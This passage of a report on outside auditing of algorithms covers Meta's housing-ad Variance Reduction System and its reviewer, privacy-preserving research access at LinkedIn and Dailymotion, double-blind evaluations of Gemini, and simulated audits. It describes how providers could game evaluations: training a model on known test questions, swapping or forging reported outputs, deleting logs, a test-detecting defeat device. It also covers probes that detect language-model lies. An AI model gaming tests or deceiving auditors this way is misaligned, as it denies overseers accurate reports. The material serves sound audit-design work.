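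Meta calculates one variance for sex, which it takes from users' profiles, and another for race, which it estimates with BISG from surnames and ZIP codes. Meta puts a user in a racial category if the BISG probability for that category reaches 50%, whereas LinkedIn uses the probabilities as weights. Meta keeps no reported or estimated race data in its user database.

### How the system adjusts bids

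When a user has a free space for an ad, Meta runs an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or take whatever other action the advertiser wants. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta's software bids on their behalf.

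The VRS changes the bid. Suppose an ad for a flat has a bid of 10, an action rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.2. Its total value is 0.7, and it loses to a rival with 0.75. If showing the ad to this user would probably reduce the variance, the system might raise the bid to 12, which brings the total value to 0.8, and the ad wins. For a user in a group that has already seen the ad too often, the system can lower the bid instead.

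The software that decides whether to raise or lower a bid receives the ad's latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. It has learned from past data whether a higher or lower bid for such a user tends to reduce the variance. The summary must contain some information about race and sex, or the adjustments would have no effect. Advertisers do not see the adjustments or what they cost.

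### Targets and results

The two sides set targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays at or below a limit of 5% or 10%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. For race, in ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the required coverage at the 10% limit rose from 72.2% in April to 81.0% in December, according to a letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). The table shows the final targets next to the results for September to December 2023, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

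| | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.5% | 86.9% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Meta met all eight targets, but only narrowly for race. The targets still allowed nearly one housing ad in five to exceed the 10% limit for race, and about four in ten to exceed the 5% limit.

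### What Guidehouse could check

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the independent reviewer. Meta proposed the firm and paid for its work, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. The agreement ruled out any firm that had already worked for either side on the case.

Every four months Meta sent Guidehouse a table with one row for each housing ad that had at least 300 impressions. A row contained:

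- a scrambled ID for the ad;
- the "potential impressions" behind the eligible ratio, broken down by sex and by estimated race;
- the ad's actual impressions, with the same breakdown;
- Meta's own figures for the two variances.

The potential impressions came from a sample of up to about 6,000 eligible users per ad, not from the whole audience.

Guidehouse could use these totals to recalculate every ad's variance and then the coverage. It could not look up a user, confirm that an impression had happened, or check that Meta had counted it under the right group. The table also did not include what advertisers paid.

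In its first report, in June 2023, Guidehouse found no difference between Meta's coverage figures and its own. The second report again verified that Meta had complied, and the third found no difference in any of the eight figures. Two reports from 2024 also found no difference. By January 2025, the U.S. Justice Department's web page on the case listed five reports.

These zeros are weaker evidence than they look because Guidehouse applied Meta's formula to Meta's numbers. The comparison could reveal an arithmetic mistake but not a false count.

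### Tests on invented users

Besides repeating the calculations, Guidehouse tested Meta's process with synthetic data, because Meta had no user-level data for it to examine. The firm invented a million users with surnames, ZIP codes and sexes, along with 1,000 housing ads, and Meta ran them through its process. Because Guidehouse had made the data, it could work out the right answers and check steps that were not visible in the totals.

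Most of the process passed Guidehouse's review. Women made up 56.09% of both the invented audience and Meta's samples from it. The number of users Meta placed in each racial category differed from Guidehouse's count by at most about 0.02%, a difference the firm attributed to the noise.

When Meta processed the same data 30 times, with fresh noise each time, the noise affected some ads much more than others. One ad's race variance stayed between 13.40% and 13.57%, while another's ranged from 1.56% to 10.79%, so noise alone could determine whether that second ad met the 5% limit or exceeded even the 10% limit.

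Much of the noise cancelled out across all the ads. For ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage at the 5% limit averaged 60.3% with noise and was 61.6% without it. Single runs ranged from 58.7% to 61.4%. That 2.7-point spread is larger than the 2.0 points by which Meta beat the equivalent target in the real data. A real reporting period presumably includes far more than 1,000 ads, which would make the total steadier.

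The noise probably did not help Meta pass. When an ad's true variance is close to zero, an error in either direction makes the measured variance larger. In Meta's tests, noise also raised the variance on average. Guidehouse added that more of the real ads were just below each limit than just above it, so noise would push more ads over the limit than under it. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on variances calculated from Meta's noisy totals.

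Questions about the test results also led Meta to discover a fault in its live system. Only 73% of the samples of eligible users contained as many people as the system had requested, and an alarm meant to catch such shortfalls had not gone off. Guidehouse counted an ad as a failure if it had used a sample of fewer than 385 users. Meta had data for only the last five weeks of the period, so Guidehouse scaled the result up to the full period. This lowered coverage by at most 0.13 points, and Meta still passed because its narrowest margin was 1.2 points.

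The discovery counts in favour of the review, since recalculating the totals would not have revealed the fault. The same exchange also showed the limits of testing on invented data, because Meta found that its live system aimed for samples of 6,000 users, while the test had used 5,000. The difference was harmless, but it meant that Guidehouse had not tested quite the same process that produced the real figures.

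### Noise of unknown size

Meta adds noise to provide differential privacy. In a passage that Guidehouse quotes, Meta says the purpose is to prevent "re-identification by any party while still enabling aggregate analyses". The company also wants to avoid creating a lasting record of anyone's race. The settlement reflected these concerns by limiting the use of sex and race data to aggregate measurements with privacy protections.

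Imana and colleagues object that Meta did not disclose ε, either in its published documents about the VRS or to Guidehouse. Meta also did not say how many impressions it collects before each noisy measurement. Noise could therefore always explain a discrepancy between Meta's figures and someone else's.

A hypothetical case shows why ε matters. Suppose the reviewer buys a test ad and knows for certain that 450 women saw it, but Meta reports 480. Suppose also that Meta uses the Laplace mechanism and each person counts once. The probability that the noise is larger than t in either direction is then

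Pr(|noise| > t) = e^(−εt)

At ε = 1, an error of more than 30 would happen by chance less than once in a trillion times, so the reviewer would have caught a false figure. At ε = 0.05, it would happen about 22% of the time, so the discrepancy would be very weak evidence that the figure was false. A reviewer who does not know ε cannot tell these cases apart. Publishing ε would not weaken users' protection, because the guarantee does not depend on keeping it secret.

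Guidehouse's 30 test runs gave it a rough idea of how large the noise was. It also had a right to request anything it considered necessary to verify compliance, and a dispute over such a request could go to court. But it bought no test ads and had no independent data to compare with Meta's figures, so the question of whether noise could explain a discrepancy never arose.

Imana and colleagues also doubt that the noise was necessary. BISG is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can estimate their race without Meta's help. The totals went to a single reviewer, presumably under strict legal terms, and Meta never explained what attack it feared. Their argument is good as it applies to race estimates, but the totals could in principle also help someone work out who had seen a particular ad, and noise protects against that too.

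They recommend keeping the noise and having future settlements require certification that the company applied it correctly. The certification would use cryptographic proofs that other researchers have proposed. It would stop a company from blaming noise for an error that noise could not have caused, but it would not show that the counts were true before the company added the noise.

### A test that needed no internal data

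Imana and colleagues also tested the VRS as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns the VRS on, and once undeclared. Meta can reject undeclared housing ads, so they advertised other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They expected that, without the VRS, the hair ad would reach mostly Black women and the golf ad mostly white men.

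For each audience, the researchers gave Meta a list of 30,000 people from North Carolina's public voter records, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. For the race tests, the researchers chose Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, so that a viewer's region revealed their race.

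Each copy of an ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and got about 1,500 impressions on average. The two copies in a pair went to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Testing six ads for race and for sex, on three audiences each, took 36 pairs and a combined budget of $1,440.

The VRS did what the settlement required. It reduced the race variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 race tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. It had less to correct for sex, because the variance was already below 5% for 15 of 18 ads without it.

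These results partly reflect the researchers' choice of benchmark. They could not see the true eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery of the ads that ran with the VRS, which was 42% Black and 58% white. Those ads were bound to look closer to their own average than the other ads. Still, the similar audiences for golf and hair product ads are hard to explain unless the system was steering them towards a common target.

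On average, an ad with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12.0% more per 1,000 people reached, so the VRS did not widen access. A single pair is unreliable because the two copies went to different audiences and so faced different competition from other advertisers, but most of the 36 pairs differed in the same direction.

The hair ad also showed that Meta's voluntary extension was weaker than the version the court supervised. When the ad was declared as housing, its audience was 43–44% Black. When it was declared as a job or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, close to the 60–65% it had without VRS. The comparison used only one ad, on three audiences, but the result is what one would expect if Meta applied looser limits where no court had set any.

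### Why meeting the target did not guarantee wider access

The settlement's metric is based on each group's share of impressions, not on how many people saw an ad. Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, each sex gets half the impressions and the variance is zero, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman. Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead.

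A platform can also reduce the variance by showing an ad to fewer people in the group that sees it most, without showing it to anyone new. Researchers call this levelling down. In four of the six pairs with the hair ad, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In one pair, the ad reached 268 fewer Black people and 36 fewer white people, which made the limit easier to meet but benefited no one.

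Coverage also counts every ad equally, whether it gets 1,000 impressions or a million. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues took 32,867 political ads, for which Meta publishes data, and assumed that housing ads vary in size in a similar way. If Meta left the largest 19% of ads uncorrected, as the 81% target for race would allow, 79% of all impressions would go uncorrected. They do not claim that Meta did this. Guidehouse had the impression counts for every ad and could have checked whether it happened, and Imana and colleagues recommend this check for future reviews.

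Fairer ad delivery does not have to reduce reach. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than one $20 campaign with the VRS, at a lower cost per person.

However, splitting budgets would be harder to combine with privacy. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split them for advertisers using the race estimates it already makes for the VRS. Meta would then have to sort individual users into campaigns by race, but the settlement let it use race only in aggregate measurements. The VRS is less efficient partly because it has to work without access to any individual's race.

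### The end of court oversight

Meta's duties to run the VRS and send a reviewer its totals lasted only as long as the agreement, which was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, last updated in November 2025, shows no request to extend that date or end oversight early. The duties expired on that date unless the two sides went back to court in the remaining months.

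Meta's use of the system for housing ads would then be voluntary, as it always was for job and credit ads. Outsiders would no longer get a review every four months, but anyone with an advertising account could repeat the paired test. If Meta had switched the system off, an ad declared as housing should reach roughly the same mix of people as its undeclared copy.

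## Platform pilots: outside researchers send questions and receive only answers

Guidehouse could only recalculate the totals that Meta sent it. In 2023, LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion tried letting outside researchers write their own analyses. The companies ran these on internal data and gave the researchers the results without showing them the records. OpenMined developed the software, PySyft, and later adapted it to test AI models while also keeping the test questions secret.

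### The Christchurch Call

In March 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. A government report found that online content had helped to radicalise him. New Zealand and France responded to the attack with the Christchurch Call, in which governments and online companies committed to eliminating terrorist and violent extremist content online and to examining whether algorithms steer people towards it.

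Outside researchers needed the companies' cooperation to study this. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* describes a year of talks with several companies, often with governments as go-betweens. In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced that they would back OpenMined's software. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, asked whether the project could achieve much without the biggest platforms.

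By the end of the first phase on November 11, 2023, four outside researchers had used PySyft at Dailymotion and LinkedIn, according to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) also mentions a collaboration with Twitter, which the case study does not list.

### From mock data to a real answer

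PySyft runs on a server in the company's own cloud. The company loads its real data and a mock version with the same columns but invented rows. Suppose the mock table lists videos, each with a title, a score for how suggestive it is, and the number of times the algorithm recommended it. A researcher downloads this table and writes code to calculate the share of all recommendations that went to highly suggestive videos. The researcher tests the code on the mock data to check that it runs, though the result is meaningless.

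The researcher then submits the code and explains the question. Staff at the company read both, and if they approve, the server runs the code on the real table and returns a single figure. If highly suggestive videos make up 5% of the catalogue, getting 5% of the recommendations would mean the algorithm does not favour them, while getting 15% would mean they receive three times their share.

OpenMined compares PySyft with two older arrangements. US government data centres make researchers travel to a secure building, leave without their results and wait for an employee to review and run their code. Other organisations offer an online service that answers a fixed set of questions, and must pay engineers to extend it whenever someone asks a new one. PySyft keeps the review but lets researchers work remotely and write their own questions.

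| Step | Whom it protects | How the company could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| The company loads real and mock data | Users and the company, because the real records stay on its servers | Leave out records or delete logs beforehand |
| The researcher writes code on mock data | Users, because the rows describe nobody | Offer only harmless columns |
| The company reviews the code | Mainly the company, which can block questions about trade secrets | Reject an awkward question |
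| The code runs on the real data | Users, because the researcher never sees their records | Run it on altered data, or run different code |
| The result leaves with noise added | Users, because the noise hides any one person's effect | Set a privacy budget too small for useful answers |

Code review catches crude attempts to extract data, such as a request to print the first hundred rows. It is less reliable when a researcher asks for the average of a group that contains only one person, because the reviewer would have to know the data to notice. Differential privacy covers such cases, and PySyft enforced a privacy budget that each company set.

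LinkedIn's table had about 70 million rows, according to OpenDP, the project whose software added the noise. Each row recorded the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. With so many rows, noise would barely affect broad totals. OpenDP does not give the size of the budget or say whether the noise protected one session or all of a user's sessions. A frequent user appears in many rows, and noise that hides one row may not hide them all. LinkedIn gave each researcher a separate budget, so four researchers with ε = 1 each could reach a combined ε of 4 by pooling their results.

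None of these steps lets the researcher verify that the answer is true. Beers and Toner warn that a company could game an audit by deleting logs or substituting a different model, and they describe protection against this as a future feature. Researchers know when a company has rejected a question, but they can't tell from a table whether data is missing. Test accounts that collect their own recommendations could provide a partial check, much as the test ads did for Meta.

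### What the researchers found

The researchers studied how LinkedIn distributes job postings across industries, how Dailymotion's algorithms treat suggestive videos, and how evenly each platform spreads recommendations. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of recommendations, and that LinkedIn spread content more evenly. According to Beers and Toner, Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

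The 75% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because viewers who choose videos for themselves may also concentrate on a few. LinkedIn's table covered only the top post in each session, so it could not show how the algorithm treated the rest of the feed. None of the questions OpenMined lists concerned extremist content, which was the reason for the initiative.

Neither OpenMined's summary nor Beers and Toner report how long the companies took to approve the code. Beers and Toner do say the process avoided extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. The first phase, which included building the software, ended nearly 14 months after the announcement.

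### A rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Dailymotion's staff could read the researchers' code before it ran. Such access would spoil many tests of AI models, since a company that has seen the questions can train its model to answer them. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) tried a way to hide the questions as well as the model.

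*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. It was a rehearsal, so GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public dataset stood in for the institute's biology questions. Both went into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read. Before anything ran, each side wrote or reviewed code using mock versions of the other's material. The processor then ran only the code that both had approved.

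Agreeing on the code and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. But everyone was on the same call, and nobody's confidential information was at risk. The organisers had also planned to measure how long each organisation took to get internal approvals, but their account gives only the time spent on the joint process.

In the trial, Anthropic could still read the institute's evaluation code, and the institute could see how the model was built, though not its weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

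### The argument for mutual privacy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that outside evaluation needs privacy on both sides and that existing methods mainly protect the company. They define the problem using sets. Let P be the information that one side wants to hide from the other, and R the information that it needs from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when

P(owner) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(owner) ≠ ∅

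Each side needs something the other wants to hide. An evaluator may want to inspect the model's weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, or to test a version without safeguards to see the worst it can do. It may also want the training data, which can show whether the model solved a problem or had already seen the answer. The owner wants assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and protecting whatever it learns. The obvious way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, but this reveals the evaluator's questions, even if the owner has no interest in them.

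Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons for keeping questions secret. If the questions end up in a model's training data, a high score no longer shows that the model can handle new problems. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set rather than their fully private questions, because every question would pass through OpenAI's servers. Questions about cyberattacks could also be dangerous if they leaked.

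Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Volkswagen's cars had software that detected the US emissions test from details such as steering position and speed, and weakened the emission controls at other times. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the test. An AI company would not need such software, because it usually knows when it is being tested and controls the model throughout. If it knows that an evaluator will count only how many frauds a model catches, it can make the model flag almost every transaction.

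They also consider two objections. The first is that the public should be able to check how evaluators work, since a secret test may be a bad test. They reply that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that only sensitive tests need secrecy. The second is that companies know their models best and can help evaluators test them. Anthropic, for example, said after one outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then waste time rediscovering what the company already knows.

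Secrecy is easier to justify for test questions than for measures. Meta and the US government agreed on a formula in advance, and a company can hardly aim for a fairness target it has not seen. Hidden code is also a problem when the data concern users, because the company cannot review it. Code review was one of the protections for users at Dailymotion, and a company that gives it up has to rely more on noise and on technical limits to what the code can do.

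### Testing Gemini with secret questions

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests in which both sides had real secrets. The model tested was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model from 2025. One evaluator, the non-profit research institute AVERI, used unreleased questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, brought its own questions about content that is harmful in Singapore.

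*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how either side can hide parts of its code as well as its data. Even secret code consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. The parties agree on a list of operations that cannot send data out, and software confirms that the hidden code uses only those. The evaluator can then be confident, without reading all of the company's code, that it will not copy the questions.

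The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code, which was also missing from the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and checked the evidence of which software was running. Such hardware protects data as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude, but here the cloud provider was Google, the company from which the evaluators wanted to hide their questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states without qualification that Google DeepMind could not see the questions. The technical report supports a weaker conclusion, that to see them Google would have had to subvert its own safeguards or exploit the code that AVERI could not inspect.

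*Double Blind Evals* gives no scores, so it shows that the organisations could run such a test but not how safely Gemini answered.

### Is privacy still a legitimate barrier?

The *OpenMined* case study concludes from the platform pilots that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. Beers and Toner say more cautiously that companies can no longer use them as "conclusive excuses". Much of the published evidence comes from people with a stake in PySyft. OpenMined thanks Beers and Toner's research centre, Google, Microsoft and Twitter for early funding and support.

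The evidence for the claim is strongest for statistical questions about user records. LinkedIn let outsiders analyse 70 million rows without giving them any of the data, so a platform that refuses a similar request on privacy grounds should have to explain why it cannot do the same. According to the case study, however, PySyft was not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

There is less evidence on security and trade secrets, and it came later. OpenMined now concedes that the 2024 trial did not protect anyone's real secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still called for "significant efficiency improvements" before such methods could work for the most advanced models. The Gemini pilot used a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many working together. In their account of the 2024 trial, Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between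 processors could leak information about a model.

Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a test by the think tank Pour Demain on a model with about 744 billion parameters. Protecting the model while recording its internal activity added 33–38% to the running time, which is probably acceptable for an occasional audit. Trask and colleagues now identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, although one attraction of the platform pilots was that they avoided lengthy legal review.

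All these companies took part voluntarily. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators have little bargaining power when a company can refuse. Beers and Toner want legislation to address this. They cite a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. Such a law could prevent refusals, but researchers would still need a way to check that a company had loaded its complete logs.

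## Three simulated audits: how much access an outside auditor needs

The researchers at LinkedIn and Dailymotion could analyse internal records but could not look inside the algorithms. Most outside audits of AI models allow even less. The auditor can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs, which is called black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is too little. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested this in an experiment and found that how much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

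### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access lets them retrain a model and inspect its weights and its activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another while processing an input). "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

Their main premise is that a model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try. An auditor can prove that a failure exists by producing one, but no finite number of queries can rule failures out. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor thought to try, and a provider that knows the test can fix its answers to the test without fixing the underlying model. With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures systematically by calculating which small changes to an input would change the output most.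 Some of the most effective attacks on closed models began as white-box attacks on open ones.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect replies and look for pandering. A white-box auditor can also check whether the activations encode the user's politics. If the auditor's classifiers cannot tell conservatives from liberals by the activations, the model probably has no basis for pandering. This is stronger evidence than many neutral replies, though a better classifier might still find a difference.

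Retraining a model can reveal abilities that its provider suppressed but did not remove, since a few harmful examples are sometimes enough to bring them back. Inspecting the training data can also help, because researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can be worse than none if it reassures regulators without good reason.

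These premises apply best to rare or hidden failures. A fairness gap is an average over many ordinary decisions, so an auditor can measure it without finding the rare inputs on which the system fails.

### Secrecy and leaky explanations

Companies object that deeper access could leak their models and trade secrets. While lobbying the EU on its AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. In an earlier paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Rohan Alur take a middle position. They treat black-box access as the necessary minimum, because it provides evidence about the actual system at less risk than stronger access, and leave open when an auditor needs more.

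Casper and colleagues reply that safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks. Auditors could run their analyses on the provider's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules could bind them, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They concede, however, that nobody yet knows how to build remote access that is both flexible and secure. An auditor who can request certain combinations of weights and activations might be able to reconstruct the weights.

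Black-box access is not safe either. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities.

Opening models up can also compromise privacy. In experiments reported in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) studied explanations that show how much each feature, such as age or income, affected a decision. They found that these explanations can help an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

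The explanations that leaked the most in the tests measured how strongly the output would react to a small change in each feature. These measurements reveal how close a person's record is to the model's decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal. Models that fit their training data too closely tend to make more confident predictions about records they were trained on, so a record far from the boundary is more likely to have been in the training data.

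More informative explanations can put privacy at greater risk. According to the research review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), explanations produced by altering the input and observing the output leak less, but may describe the model less faithfully. Another method explains a decision by showing the training records that most influenced it, which exposes those records directly. *DeepLeak* (2026) lists later attacks that used explanations to infer people's race or gender or to reconstruct their faces.

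The privacy objection to white-box access therefore has some basis. But these attacks matter most when a company gives explanations to the public, and less when the auditor works on the provider's servers and can take away only an approved result.

### Varying access, queries and computing capacity

Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits whose right answers they already knew. The auditor was a small neural network, which they call a probe. They trained it to perform the audit using whatever information it could get from the model under test.

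The researchers varied three resources: access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, which stood in for the auditor's computing capacity. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the numerical scores behind the output, and further levels added the model's hidden layers (its intermediate stages of processing), starting with the one nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

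| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the provider report the model's real answer to this query? | Is the reply a lie? |
| Models tested | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion), Qwen (72 billion) |
| Number of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | 100–3,000 for each model |
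| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie or manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

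**Fairness.** The small classifiers made yes-or-no decisions about artificial people, each described by five numbers, including one that marked the person's group. The researchers rewarded unfairness in some classifiers during training and penalised it in others, to get a wide range of gaps. They trained the probes on 1,155 classifiers and tested them on 253 others.

For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. These differences are substantial when the gap itself may be around 0.12, as in the earlier lender example.

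Access helped little because a fairness gap depends only on the model's outputs, and most of the uncertainty comes from seeing too few of them.

Greater computing capacity helped partly because of the experiment's design. The probe had to learn from examples how to turn queries and answers into an estimate, and some of the smallest probes had layers only one or two neurons wide. A human auditor who knew everyone's group could subtract one approval rate from the other on paper, but with 50 people in each group and approval rates near one half, that method has a sampling error of about 0.1. A large probe can presumably do better because it has learned how similar classifiers behave.

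**Manipulation.** In the second task, a dishonest provider answered some queries with the model's response for a different person. It chose the most similar person who had received the opposite decision with about the same model confidence. The probe had to detect the swap from a single query and response.

When the probe received only the yes-or-no decision, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Adding the numerical score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the first layer by 0.05. Even with all this access, the average AUROC was about 0.69, so an average probe missed a lot. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly at higher levels of access, and larger probes rarely helped.

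A "yes" meant for someone else looks exactly like a genuine one, but the first hidden layer's activations probably retain traces of the person they came from, because that layer works directly on the input. These traces may not match the person in the query. The simulated provider did not try to hide this and passed on the other person's activations along with the decision. A more determined provider could try to forge the activations, though Goyal and colleagues expect that forging many layers would be harder than flipping a decision.

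**Lies.** The third task used an existing collection of language-model replies. For each model, the collection had about 450 true or false statements and more than 5,000 replies, some produced under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise classified correctly. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

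Giving probes the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes trained on 100 replies with that one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for probes trained on 3,000 replies without any hidden layers. Probes given both the layer and 3,000 replies scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

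Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where full access raised the score by 0.21. A rule about access based on tests of one model might therefore be wrong for another.

The same probes scored much lower on other kinds of lies, such as when a model denied knowing something to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie it was close to 0.5 on two of the models, and more access made the results worse. The probes may have learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie rather than lying in general.

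### What the simulations leave out

Real auditors lack much of what the probes had. Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on labelled examples of manipulation from about a thousand other classifiers, and on known lies. Some of their charts also show the best of 64 runs, which they picked using the test results, whereas an auditor would not know which run was best. But better methods than these probes may exist, so the experiment does not show the most an auditor could achieve with given resources.

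It also tests only part of the case for white-box access. The probes could read activations but could not retrain the model, search for damaging inputs, or inspect training data and documents. Two of the three tasks used classifiers with only five inputs.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. The fairness result supports this best. A lender that wants to keep its model secret could offer more queries instead, and the auditor would lose little. But realistic queries describe people, so the auditor would need more of the data that privacy rules protect. The simulated auditor could also draw queries freely from a population it knew, while outside auditors often have to guess what that population looks like.

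### Auditing the wrong population

Suppose a lender's model approves half of the men and half of the women among its ordinary applicants, but would approve every man and refuse every woman with a foreign credit history. The lender currently has no applicants with a foreign credit history, so the gap between its approval rates for men and women is zero.

An auditor who does not know this tests the model on 100 men and 100 women, including 20 in each group with a foreign credit history. The model approves 40 of the 80 men without a foreign credit history and all 20 men with one, for a total of 60. It approves 40 women. The auditor reports a gap of 0.20 in approval rates, and more queries of the same kind would not correct this figure.

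The auditor can also understate the gap. If a fifth of the lender's applicants had a foreign credit history and the auditor's sample had none, the auditor would report no gap when the real one was 0.20. In the first case, the auditor at least found a real defect in the model, even though the figure is wrong for the lender's current customers.

The example is adapted from a proof by Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, that the error can be as large as the difference between the two populations. They also tested the problem by training a model on US census data from Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then measuring the gap between men and women using people from other states. The true gap was 0.01, but the estimates were off by about 0.13 on average. An auditor who treated a gap above 0.2 as unfair would have wrongly concluded that the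 model was unfair using data from any of six states, including Utah and Nebraska.

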